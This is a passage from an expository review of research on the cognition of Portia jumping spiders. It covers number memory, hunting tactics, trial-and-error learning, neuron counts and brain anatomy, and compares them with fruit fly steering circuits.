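| 1 and 3 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 2 and 6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| 3 and 4 | 1.3 | No |
| 3 and 6 | 2.0 | No |

The spiders were less willing to cross when the number of prey changed, whether it had gone up or down. If they had simply preferred larger groups, they would have been more willing to cross when the number had gone up.

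A group of two spiders also covers more of the view than one spider, so an animal could notice the change without any sense of number. Control experiments described in *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* showed that *Temnothorax albipennis* ants, which had seemed to choose nests by the number of entrances, were mainly responding to the total amount of light. Cross and Jackson changed the size and arrangement of the lures but not their number, and found no significant effect.

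The pattern in the table is further evidence that the spiders were not comparing total amounts. An animal comparing amounts usually finds large ratios easier than small ones. The spiders responded to a change between two and three prey, where the ratio is 1.5, but showed no sign of noticing a change between three and six, where it is 2. Cross and Jackson conclude that Portia africana has separate categories for one and two, and puts three or more into a single category, "many".

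The limit could come from how the spider inspects prey rather than from what it remembers. Its field of view is narrow, so it has to inspect the prey one at a time. If it stopped after finding the third, it would not learn whether there were three or six. Recording where the spiders looked from the first tower would show whether they had inspected all six.

People can recognise small numbers of objects almost instantly, an ability called subitizing. Cross and colleagues doubt that Portia does the same, because it usually takes a minute or longer to respond. They suggest that the spider slowly picks out each prey item and stores a separate representation of it. *Portia (proto-)counts on numerical competency* (Regan, 2017), a commentary from outside the research group, calls this slower process "proto-counting".

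### How long the memory lasted

Cross and colleagues write that the spider compared the scene from the second tower with one it had seen up to 21 minutes earlier. That is the time between standing on the first tower and standing on the second, but the opaque tower blocked the spider's view of the lures for only about a minute. Before that, the lures were still in place, and the spider may have been able to look at them again from the walkway.

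The number experiment is therefore good evidence of a memory lasting about a minute, similar to the 90 seconds behind the shutter. To show that the memory lasts 21 minutes, researchers would have to hide the lures from the moment the spider left the first tower. This would be worth doing because many of Portia's detours in the wild last longer than a minute, and a memory for number that faded after two minutes would be of little use on an hour-long detour.

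### Expectation or mismatch

The controls in these two experiments rule out several simple explanations. The experimenter handled the lures in every trial, so a disturbance behind the shutter or near the tower cannot account for the difference. The spiders showed no sign of preferring one kind of prey over another in trials where nothing changed. They were also not just reacting to an unfamiliar individual, because they still attacked the turned lures in the shutter experiment, which were different specimens from the first ones.

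The spider must therefore have retained some information about the first scene while it was out of view, and that information must have affected what the spider did next. This is enough to call the information a representation, but it is less certain that the spider expected anything. Although the method is called "expectancy violation", a spider could fail the test without predicting what it would see.

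The first look at the prey may prepare the spider for a particular attack. Portia uses different tactics against different prey, so a spider that has prepared to leap at an Argyrodes might not be ready to leap at anything else. Its readiness to act would be a record of the first prey, but it would not have predicted that the same prey would return. This would explain the results with different kinds of prey, including why orientation had no effect. It explains the results with different numbers of prey less convincingly, unless Portia also attacks two spiders differently from one.

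The spider might also take the change as a sign of danger. If it sees one kind of spider disappear and another kind appear in the same place, there may now be two spiders nearby, one of them out of sight, so leaving would be sensible. The same could apply when two prey become one, because the missing spider might be hunting the Portia. When one prey becomes two, the danger is in plain view. This explanation requires the spider to remember what it saw and respond to the difference, but not to have expected the scene to stay the same.

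In *Can spiders really count?*, an interview with Cross and Jackson, Milne (2017) reports that the spiders in the number experiment hesitated when the number had changed. Regan likewise writes that they spent more time inspecting the new scene. A violated expectation would explain the hesitation, but the other explanations account for it about as well, since a spider that has noticed a new danger should also look more carefully.

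Some experiments with babies provide a better test. The baby sees one object go behind a screen, then a second. When the screen drops, there are either two objects or only one. Babies tend to look longer at the single object, although they have never seen the two together. To be surprised, they must have worked out what should be there. Portia has only had the simpler task of comparing a scene with one it has already seen, so *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates* goes too far when it suggests that the spider can carry out "spontaneous operations" on numbers. Researchers could give Portia a similar test with a fairly small change to the apparatus, by lowering two lures behind a screen one at a time.

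These studies did not test whether Portia combines what it remembers, such as the number of prey and their location. A spider that saw two prey on the left and one on the right might remember the group sizes and both positions, but not which group was where. An experimenter could show it both groups from the first tower, then swap them while it climbed the second. The total number of prey, their kind and the two positions would stay the same, so only a spider that had stored number and place together would have a reason to turn back.

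Cross and Jackson told Milne that they were planning a related experiment to test whether Portia can track the number of prey and the number of rival Portia at the same time. Rivals often hunt in the same neighbourhood, and the spiders seem to take account of them. When Portia africana settles near prey to wait, it prefers a place where one other Portia is already waiting over a place with none, two or three. But the spider can make that choice while looking at the scene, so it does not have to remember the number.

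## How Portia chooses and adjusts its hunting tactics

Portia africana may have held back when its prey changed behind the shutter because it had already prepared a particular attack. Portia has many attacks to choose from. It lures some prey, stalks others and creeps up behind the most dangerous ones, and it often changes tactics partway through a hunt.

A tactic can suit the prey for several reasons. Natural selection may have given the spider a ready response to that kind of prey. The spider may use trial and error, keeping whatever works. Or it may compare the available tactics and choose one before trying any.

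Experiments can distinguish these explanations. An inherited tactic should appear the first time a laboratory-reared spider meets the prey. If the spider is using trial and error, its next move should depend on the result of its last attempt. The best evidence that it selects a tactic in advance is a correct first attempt at a problem whose solution it could not have inherited.

### Plucking the silk

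Most web-building spiders see poorly and sense their surroundings through tension and vibration in their silk. In *Reading a Spider's Mind*, Jackson and Harland describe the web as both a trap and part of its owner's sensory equipment. A Portia that steps onto the web can see the owner and controls much of what the owner feels. Its use of false signals to lure or control prey is called aggressive mimicry.

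Portia can pluck or slap the silk with any of its eight legs and two palps (short, leg-like limbs beside the mouth), and flick its abdomen up and down. It moves each of these 11 parts independently. If each part could only be still or moving, there would be 2¹¹ − 1 = 2,047 combinations, before counting differences in speed, force or rhythm. Some of these are impossible because the spider has to stand on something, but too many remain for it to try them all on every web.

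*Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey* (Jackson and Wilcox, 1993) reports evidence from observation and experiments that Portia narrows down its signals by trial and error. It starts by sending a wide variety of signals and detects how the web's resident responds by sight, through the silk, or both. When a signal brings a useful response, Portia keeps repeating that one. Otherwise, it tries something new.

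The useful response depends partly on the size of the prey. Jackson writes that a Portia stronger than the resident spider can imitate a trapped insect and wait for the resident to approach. The same trick could provoke a full attack from a large, powerful spider, so Portia instead uses signals that draw it in slowly, or repeats a monotonous signal that seems to keep it calm while Portia walks up to it. Portia has a use for both approaches because it catches web-builders from about a tenth of its own size to twice its size. Jackson gives no figures for how often Portia uses each approach, so it is hard to judge how closely it matches its signals to prey size.

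Portia needs different tactics for pholcids, a family of web-builders with very long legs. If Portia touches a pholcid's leg, the pholcid may wrap it in silk and eat it, so Portia has to reach the body before touching a leg. Jackson describes Portia varying its signals until the pholcid has turned into a position that leaves a clear path to its body. If that is right, Portia does more than repeat whatever signals bring the prey closer, because the useful response here is a change of position.

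*Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana* (Jackson and Nelson, 2011) added a fourth species to the three already known to find signals by trial and error. Li and Jackson (1996) reported in *Prey-specific capture behaviour and prey preferences of myrmicophagic and araneophagic jumping spiders* that Portia's relatives Brettus, Cyrba and Gelotia also combine fixed signals with trial and error. These genera are generally more likely than Portia to stay near the edge of the web.

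Jackson and Wilcox call Portia's way of adjusting its signals at least a limited form of learning, and it may not be much more than that. A spider could do it by remembering its last signal, checking the response, and then repeating or changing the signal, without having to predict the response to a signal it had not yet sent. To look for longer-lasting learning, researchers could test whether a Portia that has caught one kind of spider starts with the signal that worked when it meets the same kind a week later.

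### Tactics that need no practice

Trial and error is risky when the prey can kill the hunter. Suppose, for illustration, that each badly chosen signal had a 2% chance of provoking a fatal attack. A Portia that had to send 20 bad signals before finding a good one would have about a 33% chance of dying first (1 − 0.98²⁰). Starting with a signal that was likely to work would avoid much of this risk.

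Portia seems to have ready-made signals for some common prey. Jackson expected to find only a few, because he thought a small brain would have little room for them, but he and his colleagues kept finding more, perhaps as many as 20. Portia often uses these signals only to begin the hunt. If the prey loses interest or starts to approach too fast, Portia switches to trial and error.

The Queensland population of Portia fimbriata has some of the most specialised tactics. It lives among unusually large numbers of other jumping spiders, which have sharp eyes and hunt in the open. According to Li and Jackson, it stalks these spiders by walking especially slowly, pulling its palps back out of sight, and freezing if the prey turns to face it. Eventually it comes up from behind and attacks.

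Portia fimbriata has a separate tactic for Euryattus, a jumping spider whose females shelter in hanging rolled-up leaves. It imitates the courtship signals of a male Euryattus and attacks when the female comes out. None of the other Portia populations that researchers had studied lives alongside Euryattus. The tactic is probably inherited, because a Portia would be unlikely to discover another species' courtship signals by chance. The match between tactic and habitat does not prove this, though, because wild spiders also have more chance to learn about the prey around them.

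An inherited tactic can still respond to what the prey is doing. A stalking Portia freezes or walks on depending on which way the prey is facing. Jackson and Harland report that Portia can also tell a spider from its eggs and can tell whether a spider is feeding. It can make both distinctions by sight alone, even when nothing moves. A Portia that inherited enough of these abilities could behave very flexibly without working anything out.

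### Walking while the web shakes

Jackson and Wilcox found another of Portia's tactics because the wind kept spoiling their field recordings of its web signals. They noticed that Portia tended to walk quickly towards the resident spider when the wind blew.

In *Spiderweb smokescreens*, Wilcox, Jackson and Gentile (1996) tested how four species of Portia respond when a web is disturbed, mainly by blowing air on it or shaking it with a magnet. All four species moved significantly further while the web was shaking than when it was still, and they attacked more often. The disturbance seems to help partly by making it harder for the resident spider to sense Portia's steps.

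Portia moved further on a shaking web only when its target was a spider, not a live insect, an insect wrapped in silk or an egg sac, so the shaking was not simply agitating it. Portia could also tell the place that was shaking from the place where the prey was, which means it was not just heading for whatever moved.

The prey's own activity can also provide cover for Portia's approach. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes Portia fimbriata advancing on Zosis, a web-building spider, while the Zosis wraps an insect.

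Jackson writes that when there is no wind, Portia can hide the faint vibrations of its footsteps by shaking the web in a way that resembles a breeze. This looks more like forethought than waiting for the wind does, because the spider creates the conditions it needs. However, shaking the web while walking could be a single inherited pattern of movement that Portia uses to stalk spiders in still air.

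The assassin bug Stenolemus bituberus, an insect that also hunts spiders in their webs, uses the wind similarly. Wignall, Jackson and colleagues (2011) found that it stepped more often and more continuously during windy periods, and was more likely to catch the spider. Wind did not change its behaviour in an empty web. Both predators would need only a simple rule, which is to walk faster when the web shakes and a spider is in it. This rule depends only on current conditions, so neither animal has to look ahead.

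### Spitting spiders with and without eggs

Around Los Baños, a lowland rainforest area in the Philippines, Portia labiata often hunts Scytodes pallidus, a spitting spider that itself preys on jumping spiders. Scytodes spits a sticky gum that can hit prey as far as ten body lengths away. A hunter can stay out of the line of fire by approaching from behind.

In *Predator–Prey Interactions Between Aggressive-Mimic Jumping Spiders and Araneophagic Spitting Spiders*, Jackson, Li, Fijn and colleagues (1998) compared how three species of Portia, including three populations of Portia labiata, hunt spitting spiders. Only the Los Baños population consistently plucked the web softly with their palps, took a detour and then leapt. They caught more spitting spiders and were better at avoiding the gum these spiders spit. Soft plucking makes the spitting spider move about in the open, whereas other signals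 may provoke it to attack.

The Los Baños spiders had grown up in a laboratory and had never met a spitting spider, so they had no chance to learn about this prey beforehand. Their behavior is therefore much better evidence of an inherited tactic than a match between tactic and habitat is.

In 2002, Jackson's team tested whether Portia also takes account of how dangerous an individual spitting spider is. A female Scytodes carries her eggs in her jaws and has to let go of them before she can spit. The team measured how much this reduced the danger by putting a slightly drugged jumping spider of another species, Phintella aequinosus, on the web about 50 mm from the Scytodes. Within ten minutes, 15 of the 20 females without eggs spat, compared with one of the 30 females with eggs.

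The team then left jumping spiders and spitting spiders together in pairs for 24 hours. Each row of the table covers 60 pairs.

| Jumping spider | Female Scytodes | Jumping spider killed | Scytodes killed | Both survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portia labiata | Without eggs | 14 | 28 | 18 |
| Portia labiata | With eggs | 0 | 54 | 6 |
| Phintella aequinosus | Without eggs | 54 | 0 | 6 |
| Phintella aequinosus | With eggs | 8 | 0 | 52 |

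Female prey spiders without eggs killed almost a quarter of the Portia in a day, while those with eggs killed none. A Portia that could tell them apart would benefit from treating them differently.

For the main test, the team clipped a leaf to a stand on a table, with a Scytodes in her web on its underside. The lower end of the leaf hung 50 mm above the table. A juvenile Portia started in a small dish directly below. It could leap straight onto the leaf, or walk 300 mm to the base of the stand, climb up and cross an arm to reach the leaf from above. Each Portia took the test twice, once with each kind of female, in random order. None of the Portia had any experience of spitting spiders.

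The team compared Portia from Los Baños with Portia from Sagada, a highland pine forest where Scytodes pallidus does not live.

| Routes taken in the two tests | Los Baños | Sagada |
|---|---|---|
| Detour to the female without eggs, leap at the female with eggs | 10 | 5 |
| Leap at the female without eggs, detour to the female with eggs | 1 | 4 |
| Detour to both | 14 | 6 |
| Leap at both | 2 | 7 |
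| Total | 27 | 22 |

The Los Baños spiders took the detour to 24 of the 27 females without eggs (89%). They also took it to 15 of the 27 with eggs (56%), even though those females are safer. The evidence that they adjusted comes from the 11 spiders that used different routes for the two kinds of female. Ten of them took the detour only for the female without eggs (p = 0.007).

The Sagada spiders took the detour to 11 of the 22 females without eggs and 10 of the 22 with eggs, so they showed no sign of adjusting. (The chi-square value the team published for them, 1.80, does not match these counts, which give 0.11. Neither value is close to significant.)

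The detour took much longer than leaping. The Los Baños spiders that changed route took a median of 3 minutes to reach the silk after leaping and 40 minutes by the detour. Los Baños spiders that took the detour both times were also slower when the female had no eggs, with a median of 57 minutes compared with 31 when she had eggs. Some spiders that did not change their route may therefore still have been more careful with the more dangerous prey.

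### What the spitting-spider test can show

The effect of eggs was significant in the Los Baños spiders and not in the Sagada spiders, but this does not establish that the two populations differ. Among the spiders that changed route, the split was 10 to 1 in Los Baños and 5 to 4 in Sagada, and an exact test comparing these splits gives a p-value of about 0.13. The populations differed much more clearly with females without eggs. Los Baños spiders took the detour 89% of the time and Sagada spiders 50%, a gap that would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. Los Baños spiders are therefore more cautious with this prey, but it is less certain that only they adjust to the eggs.

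Jackson's team also warned that spiders from different habitats might respond differently to the laboratory itself. For example, the Sagada spiders could be less willing to climb that kind of stand. Researchers could check this by giving both populations the same choice of routes to a prey spider that lives in both habitats.

Portia may have been responding to something other than danger. It eats other spiders' eggs, so a female carrying eggs offers a bigger meal, and a hungry Portia might take the faster route to reach it. The females with eggs had also mated, and the others had not. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the eggs from some females just before the test and leaving the eggs nearby in the web, so that the food would still be there but the female would be able to spit.

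Each Portia chose its route before touching the web, so it selected its tactic in advance. It could have done this by following a rule such as "leap if she is holding eggs, otherwise go round", without working out that one female was safer. Such a rule could have evolved by natural selection in the Los Baños population. Following it would not in itself be planning as defined for the route experiments, because the rule depends on the prey, not on where each route leads. The spider would still have to find the way round, and might plan that part.

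Jackson's team considered whether the 15 detours to females with eggs, and the three leaps at females without them, were mistakes. They suggested that unpredictable behaviour might fit better with the common-sense idea of an animal making up its own mind than with a reflex. But inconsistent choices are weak evidence of complex thinking, because a simple rule would also produce them if the spider sometimes failed to see the eggs.

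### Escaping from an island

Portia's use of trial and error in webs might be a skill that works only with prey. In *Trial-and-error solving of a confinement problem by a jumping spider, Portia fimbriata*, Jackson, Carter and Tarsitano (2001) tested whether the spider could also use trial and error on a problem it would be unlikely to meet in nature. They put the spider on a small island inside a ring-shaped atoll in a tray of water.

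A spider could leave the island by stepping into the water and swimming to the atoll, or by leaping about halfway and swimming the rest. Before each test, the experimenters chose at random which method would work. If the spider used that method, they made waves behind it with a small plastic scoop to help it reach the atoll. If it used the other, they made waves that pushed it back to the island. They then recorded which method it used on its next attempt.

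Spiders that had reached the atoll usually used the same method again to get to the edge of the tray, and spiders that had ended up back on the island usually switched. Both results are needed to show that the outcome mattered, because its effect is measured by the difference between how often spiders repeat their method after a success and how often they repeat it after a failure. This difference is zero if spiders always repeat their first choice (100% after either outcome) or choose at random each time (50% after either outcome). It is 100 percentage points if they always repeat what worked and always drop what failed.

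The two Philippine populations differed on this task too. Jackson, Cross and Carter reported in *Geographic Variation in a Spider's Ability to Solve a Confinement Problem* (2006) that Los Baños spiders solved the problem significantly more often than Sagada spiders. After a failure, about three-quarters of the Los Baños spiders switched methods, while the Sagada spiders almost always repeated the same one. In a second experiment, where the first choice always failed, the Sagada spiders still made little use of trial and error, even with repeated chances to respond.

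Los Baños spiders also rely more on trial and error than Sagada spiders do when they signal in webs. Cross and colleagues point out that Los Baños spiders live among a much wider range of prey spiders. A spider with more varied prey may benefit more from working out its signals as it hunts.

In 2015, Cross and Jackson published island tests of nine species from Portia's subfamily. The seven that use aggressive mimicry (Portia africana, Portia schultzi, two species of Brettus and three of Cyrba) all repeated methods that had worked and switched from those that had failed. There was no evidence that the other two, Cocalus gibbosus and Paracyrba wanlessi, solved the problem, and neither is known to use aggressive mimicry.

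Paracyrba specialises in mosquitoes, so it also differs from the successful species in diet. Cocalus is a better comparison because, like them, it invades webs and prefers to eat spiders. Its failure suggests that success on the island is linked to finding signals by trial and error, not just to eating spiders. Cross and colleagues suggest that this trial-and-error ability evolved for web signalling and that the spiders can also apply it to new problems.

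The split of seven successful species to two failures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the seven come from only three genera, and close relatives may have inherited the ability from the same ancestor. The two that failed may also have been less motivated to leave the island. The difference between the Los Baños and Sagada populations helps because it links the same two skills within a single species.

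The outcome of the first attempt also determined where the spider made its next choice, which was on the atoll after a success and on the island after a failure. Spiders might tend to repeat a choice in a new place and try a different one in a familiar place. Researchers could test this by moving some of the unsuccessful spiders to the atoll before their second attempt.

A spider could not have planned its escape from the island, because nothing it could see showed which method would work. Even a perfect planner would have been right only half the time on its first attempt. In the route experiments, by contrast, the spider could see from the tower which path led to the prey, but it had only one trial, so it could not learn from a mistake. Success in one kind of experiment is therefore not evidence of the ability tested in the other.

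### Flexible behaviour without foresight

Daniel Dennett uses the term Popperian creature for an animal that tests possible actions mentally before trying them. His scheme also includes two simpler kinds of problem-solver, Darwinian creatures, which rely on solutions built in by natural selection, and Skinnerian creatures, which try things out and learn from the consequences. Portia seems to do both when it hunts, so researchers who call it Popperian have to show that it also tests actions mentally.

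The table sorts the main results by what the spider's behaviour depended on.

| Behaviour | What it depended on | What it is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced Los Baños spiders pluck a spitting spider's web softly | The kind of prey | An inherited tactic |
| Portia walks further when the web shakes | The disturbance and the kind of prey | A response to present conditions, probably inherited |
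| Portia repeats web signals that bring a useful response | The result of its last signal | Trial and error |
| Spiders on the island switch after a failure | The result of their last attempt | Trial and error |
| Los Baños spiders more often leap at females with eggs | The state of the prey before the approach | Selection in advance, possibly by an inherited rule |
| Spiders take the one path that leads to prey | The layout they saw before leaving the tower | Selection in advance, using information about where the paths lead |

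Only the last result clearly requires the spider to have information about where its available actions lead. Jackson accepted in 1995 that it was easy to imagine building a "mindless robot" that could use trial and error and move under cover of the wind. The robot would need a set of movements, a sensor for the prey's response and a record of its last movement, but it would not need to compare the likely results of two movements before making one.

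Several such processes together could produce a hunt that looks planned from start to finish. A Portia might pluck the web softly because it inherited that tendency, keep to a signal because the resident spider has just turned round, and walk forward because the wind is blowing. After an hour, it might reach the resident from behind and kill it. Each step would have suited the situation, but the Portia need not have had the final attack in mind when it began.

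Researchers could test for foresight in web signalling with a lure they control. They could first let Portia learn that one signal brings the lure to the left side of the web and another brings it to the right, then block Portia's way to the left side. A spider that anticipates where each signal will bring the lure should choose the signal for the right side on its first attempt, while one that only repeats what has worked would have no reason to prefer either signal until one failed.

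## What is known about the spider's brain

Fewer Portia attacked when their prey changed out of sight, so something in the spider's brain must have kept a record of what the prey was like. Behaviour alone cannot show where that record is or what form it takes. Recording from brain cells while a spider walks a detour would be the direct way to find out, but nobody appears to have done this with a spider of any species. Researchers know the main parts of a jumping spider's brain and have some recordings from spiders that were unable to walk. Much more is known about fruit flies, in which researchers have found cells that signal the direction the fly is trying to go.

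### How many neurons a jumping spider has

Nobody has counted the neurons in a jumping spider's brain. Cross and colleagues give a figure in the tens of thousands, but it comes from estimates for much larger spiders. *The Physiology of High-Order Visual Neurons in the Jumping Spider (Salticidae)* (Sivertsen, 1989) cites one such estimate, Babu and Barth's 1984 figure of 50,000 to 100,000 neurons for the wandering spider *Cupiennius*. Geggel, in *Creepy*, quotes the neurobiologist Gil Menda as saying that jumping spiders have "only one hundred thousand neurons". That number is the top of the *Cupiennius* range and may be the same estimate.

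One can also estimate the number of cells from the size of the brain and the size of its cells. *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains* gives these measurements for the orb-weaver Leucauge mariana. In an adult, the outer layer of the brain, which holds the cell bodies, has a volume of 88.3 million cubic microns. The average cell body is 10.72 microns across, so its volume is about 645 cubic microns if it is a sphere. Dividing the volume of the layer by the volume of a cell body gives about 137,000 cells.

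The true number is probably lower, because round cells leave gaps between them. If the cells filled 64% of the space, as randomly packed balls do, there would be about 88,000. An error of 10% in the diameter would change either figure by a quarter or more. Cell size also varies within one brain. *Neurobiology and vision of jumping spiders* (Hill 2022) lists cell nuclei in Phidippus from 4 microns across in some visual cells to about 15 microns near the nerve centres for the legs.

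The same calculation for a Leucauge spiderling gives about 123,000 cells before allowing for gaps, although its brain has only 4% of the volume of an adult's. Sivertsen reports that the number of neurons seems to stay constant as a spider grows, while the cells get larger. The 4 mm juveniles in the 2019 causeway experiment therefore probably had about as many neurons as adult Portia.

Raji and Potter (2021), in *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains*, broke fruit fly brains down into loose nuclei, stained them and counted an average of 199,380 neurons per brain. If the spider estimates are roughly right, a jumping spider has fewer neurons than a much smaller fly. The comparison is inexact because a spider's brain is fused with the nerve centres for its legs, which in a fly lie outside the brain.

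A single neuron in a human brain can have tens of thousands of connections, and a spider may have only about that many neurons in total. Cross and colleagues infer that Portia's abilities must depend on interactions between individual neurons, because it lacks the huge populations of cells that work together in a primate. Having so few neurons limits how Portia could plan but does not rule out planning. For example, searching backward along two rampways involves only a handful of places.

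### From the eyes into the brain

A spider's brain surrounds its gullet. The part above the gullet handles vision and combines information from the senses, while the part below mainly serves the legs. Sivertsen cites measurements from 1928 in which the visual centres made up 25% of the brain's mass in jumping spiders, compared with 7 to 12% in wolf spiders and 3 to 4% in sedentary species.

Anatomists divide the brain into neuropils, regions where neurons connect. Philip Steinhoff and his colleagues have mapped the neuropils of Marpissa muscosa, a relative of the shore-dwelling spider in the four-route experiment. Signals from its principal eyes pass through two neuropils and then reach the arcuate body, a crescent-shaped structure that crosses the midline at the back of the brain. The secondary eyes have their own neuropils, which connect to the arcuate body and to the paired mushroom bodies.

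Steinhoff (2023), in *Foraging behavior, neuroanatomy and neuroplasticity in cursorial and stationary hunting spiders*, found that the principal-eye pathway is the same in the jumping spider *Marpissa muscosa* and in *Cupiennius*, but that *M. muscosa* has an extra neuropil that combines signals from two pairs of secondary eyes. Steinhoff suggests that this may allow faster decisions about movement.

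If Portia's brain has the same layout, the fine detail it gathers while scanning a route goes mainly to the arcuate body. Biologists often treat the mushroom bodies as a centre for learning and memory on the basis of work on insects, where they mostly handle signals from the antennae. In spiders, as Hill points out, they belong to the visual system of the secondary eyes, but this does not seem to hold for all species. The orb-weaver Uloborus diversus, which can build its web in the dark, has complete mushroom bodies, while Steinhoff could find none in the house spider Parasteatoda tepidariorum.

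Researchers can study what a neuropil does by testing whether it grows with use. In *Sensory Enrichment and Deprivation During Development*, Steinhoff, Mouginot and Uhl (2025) reared the jumping spider Marpissa muscosa for more than ten months with videos of flies and other spiders, recorded vibrations, both, or neither. Extra visual experience did not enlarge the visual neuropils, and differences between families accounted for much of the variation. In an earlier experiment by Steinhoff's group, jumping spiders from bare containers had smaller brains than those from enriched ones. Laboratory rearing may therefore affect the brains of the Portia used in detour experiments, but it is unclear which part of the experience matters.

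### The arcuate body and the insect central complex

Sivertsen lists several proposed functions for the arcuate body: carrying out the final stage of visual processing, combining information from different senses, and controlling inherited behaviour. The last idea came from orb-weavers, which build webs without having to learn how and seemed to have an especially large arcuate body. Later comparisons count against it, because the arcuate body takes up roughly the same share of the brain in web-builders and in spiders that hunt by sight.

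The most detailed recent map of a spider's brain is in *A three-dimensional immunofluorescence atlas of the brain of the hackled-orb weaver spider* (Artiushin, Corver and Gordus, 2026). They combined scans of six *Uloborus diversus* brains into one reference brain, then used stains to show which regions contain particular chemical messengers. eLife's *Orb weaver brains under the microscope* describes it as the first standardised brain atlas for any spider. No equivalent seems to exist for a jumping spider.

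The atlas shows an arcuate body with two lobes, each with at least two layers, and signs of repeated columns running across them. This layout resembles part of the central complex, a group of connected neuropils in the middle of an insect's brain that helps the insect keep track of its direction. Artiushin and colleagues also found two structures near the arcuate body that look like other parts of the central complex. They suggest that these structures and the arcuate body together could be the spider's equivalent of the central complex.

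Biologists disagree about whether the two structures have a common evolutionary origin. *The allometry of the arcuate body in the postembryonic development* takes the view that they do not, and therefore prefers the name "arcuate body" to the older "central body". Artiushin and colleagues consider the question unsettled. They could seldom trace a nerve fibre from one region to another with their stains, so they could not tell whether the spider's structures connect the way an insect's do.

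### Recordings from jumping spiders

A jumping spider's body fluid is under pressure, so a cut can quickly bleed it to death. Ramanujan (2014), in *Researchers record sight neurons in jumping spider brain (w/ Video)*, describes how Menda and his colleagues at Cornell University avoided this in *Phidippus audax* by making a hole so small that it sealed itself around a hair-thin electrode. A 3D-printed harness held the spider in front of a screen, and blinders covered some of its eyes.

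Neurons in the visual part of the brain fired in bursts when an image of a fly moved across the screen. They responded very little when the team covered one set of eyes, but responded to the same image when different sets were open together. Paul Shamble, a member of the team, concluded that the brain needs "all the eyes open" to process information. Shamble and others later recorded responses to sound in the same species, and Nelson cites this as evidence that jumping spiders may hear predators.

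Cornell said in its announcement that nobody had succeeded in recording from a jumping spider's brain before, but Sivertsen had done so at the California Institute of Technology in the 1980s. He fixed 50 female Phidippus in wax, cut a small opening with the tip of a syringe needle, and lowered an electrode about a millimetre into the brain. He recorded from 150 single cells or small clusters, 64 of which responded to visual stimuli.

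Sivertsen mapped 22 cells that responded to one principal eye alone, so Shamble's conclusion cannot be true of every visual cell. The sharpest layer of that eye's retina covers a strip only 2 degrees wide and 20 degrees high, yet 18 of the 22 cells responded to stimuli over a larger area than the retina could cover without moving. Each cell's area also stayed in the same place relative to the spider's body, even in recordings that lasted hours. Sivertsen concluded that the brain combines the image with information about where the retina is pointing. The retina might instead have followed the stimulus, making the area look larger than it was. Tracking the retina during recording would help distinguish these explanations.

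Some cells also seemed to take account of distance. A cell with a fixed angle of view should respond to a larger patch of the screen as the screen moves away, but in these cells the patch stopped growing beyond a certain distance. Sivertsen suggests that such cells could help a spider judge the size of its prey.

Cells that signal where something is, regardless of where the retina is pointing, would be useful to a Portia that has to piece together a route from narrow views. But Portia also turns its whole body as it scans, and Sivertsen's spiders could not turn. His recordings do not show whether any cell keeps track of a place when the body moves or after the place has gone out of sight. Phidippus must have some way of keeping track, because Hill's spiders turned towards flies that he had removed.

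### How a fruit fly steers towards a goal

Two 2024 studies in Nature, one by Mussells Pires and colleagues and the other by Westeinde and colleagues, show what neural evidence for a goal can look like. A fruit fly walking on a floating ball in a simple virtual scene will often keep to one direction for minutes at a time, and that direction differs from fly to fly. If the experimenters rotate the scene, the fly turns to resume its original course.

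Mussells Pires and colleagues found cells in the fly's central complex whose activity matched this preferred direction. When the scene rotated, the fly's heading signal changed with it, but these cells' goal signal tended to stay where it was. The team then used light to activate different parts of this group of cells. The direction the flies walked depended on which part the light activated, so the goal signal influences where a fly goes.

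The circuit turns the goal into a movement as follows:

1. One group of cells signals the fly's current heading relative to its surroundings.
2. Another group signals the goal direction, measured against the same surroundings.
3. Both signals reach two sets of steering cells, one for right turns and one for left turns. The heading signal arrives shifted clockwise in the right-turn set and anticlockwise in the left-turn set.
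4. Each set is most active when its shifted heading matches the goal, and the fly turns towards the side with the more active set.

A simplified version shows why this works. Let h be the heading and g the goal, both measured clockwise, and let each shift be 60 degrees. The activity of the two sets is then

R = 1 + cos(h + 60° − g) and L = 1 + cos(h − 60° − g).

The difference, R − L, is about 1.73 × sin(g − h). A positive result means a right turn.

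| Fly's heading | R | L | R − L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° left of the goal | 1.87 | 0.13 | 1.73 | Strong right turn |
| 30° left of the goal | 1.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | Right turn |
| At the goal | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 | Straight on |
| 30° right of the goal | 1.00 | 1.87 | −0.87 | Left turn |
| Directly away from the goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No turn |

Real neurons can approximate a cosine calculation by responding disproportionately when two strong inputs arrive together. If they only added the heading and goal signals, the total activity in each set would be the same however well the signals matched.

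As the last row shows, a fly facing directly away from its goal gets no signal to turn. Westeinde and colleagues found a third set of cells that helps with this problem. These cells are most active when the fly's heading is far from its goal direction, and they strengthen its steering so that even a slight imbalance between left and right produces a quick turn.

### From a direction to a route

The fly's goal signal represents an angle. On the reversed routes tested in 1997, a Portia that steered by the angle of its prey would have walked the wrong way. The same kind of circuit could have taken it to the correct pole only if another process had first worked out which pole led to the prey and set the goal angle to match. The longest of those routes also had five bends, so a spider steering this way would have needed a new angle at each bend and a cue for when to change.

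An angle also says nothing about distance, which Hill's Phidippus took into account when they turned towards a missing fly.

Recordings from the spider's brain could show whether a cell signals the direction of the prey or the next place to go. An experimenter could keep the prey in one place and change which of two poles connects to it. A cell that signals the prey's direction should respond the same way to both layouts, while one that signals the next place to go should respond differently. If that difference appeared before the spider left its lookout, it would be much more direct evidence of planning than the spider's choice of pole.

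The fly's circuit may not exist in spiders. Nelson puts the split between spiders and insects at about 400 million years ago, so the two groups have had plenty of time to evolve different ways of steering. The fly researchers also had a detailed wiring diagram that showed which cells connected the heading signal to the steering system. Spider researchers have no such diagram and have not yet identified a heading cell in the arcuate body.

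## Whether the spider represents a goal

No recording from a spider's brain shows where the spider is trying to go, so evidence that it represents a goal has to come from behaviour. In 2016, Cross and Jackson reported that spiders took the right walkway after the prey had gone, and called this "genuine cognition based on representation". Their claim is about representation in general, and a spider could remember a pole or a direction without representing what it would gain by going there.

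The argument that Portia represents a goal needs more steps:

1. The spider's choice of path depends on the prey and the routes it saw from its lookout.
2. The prey is missing or out of sight when the spider acts on that choice.
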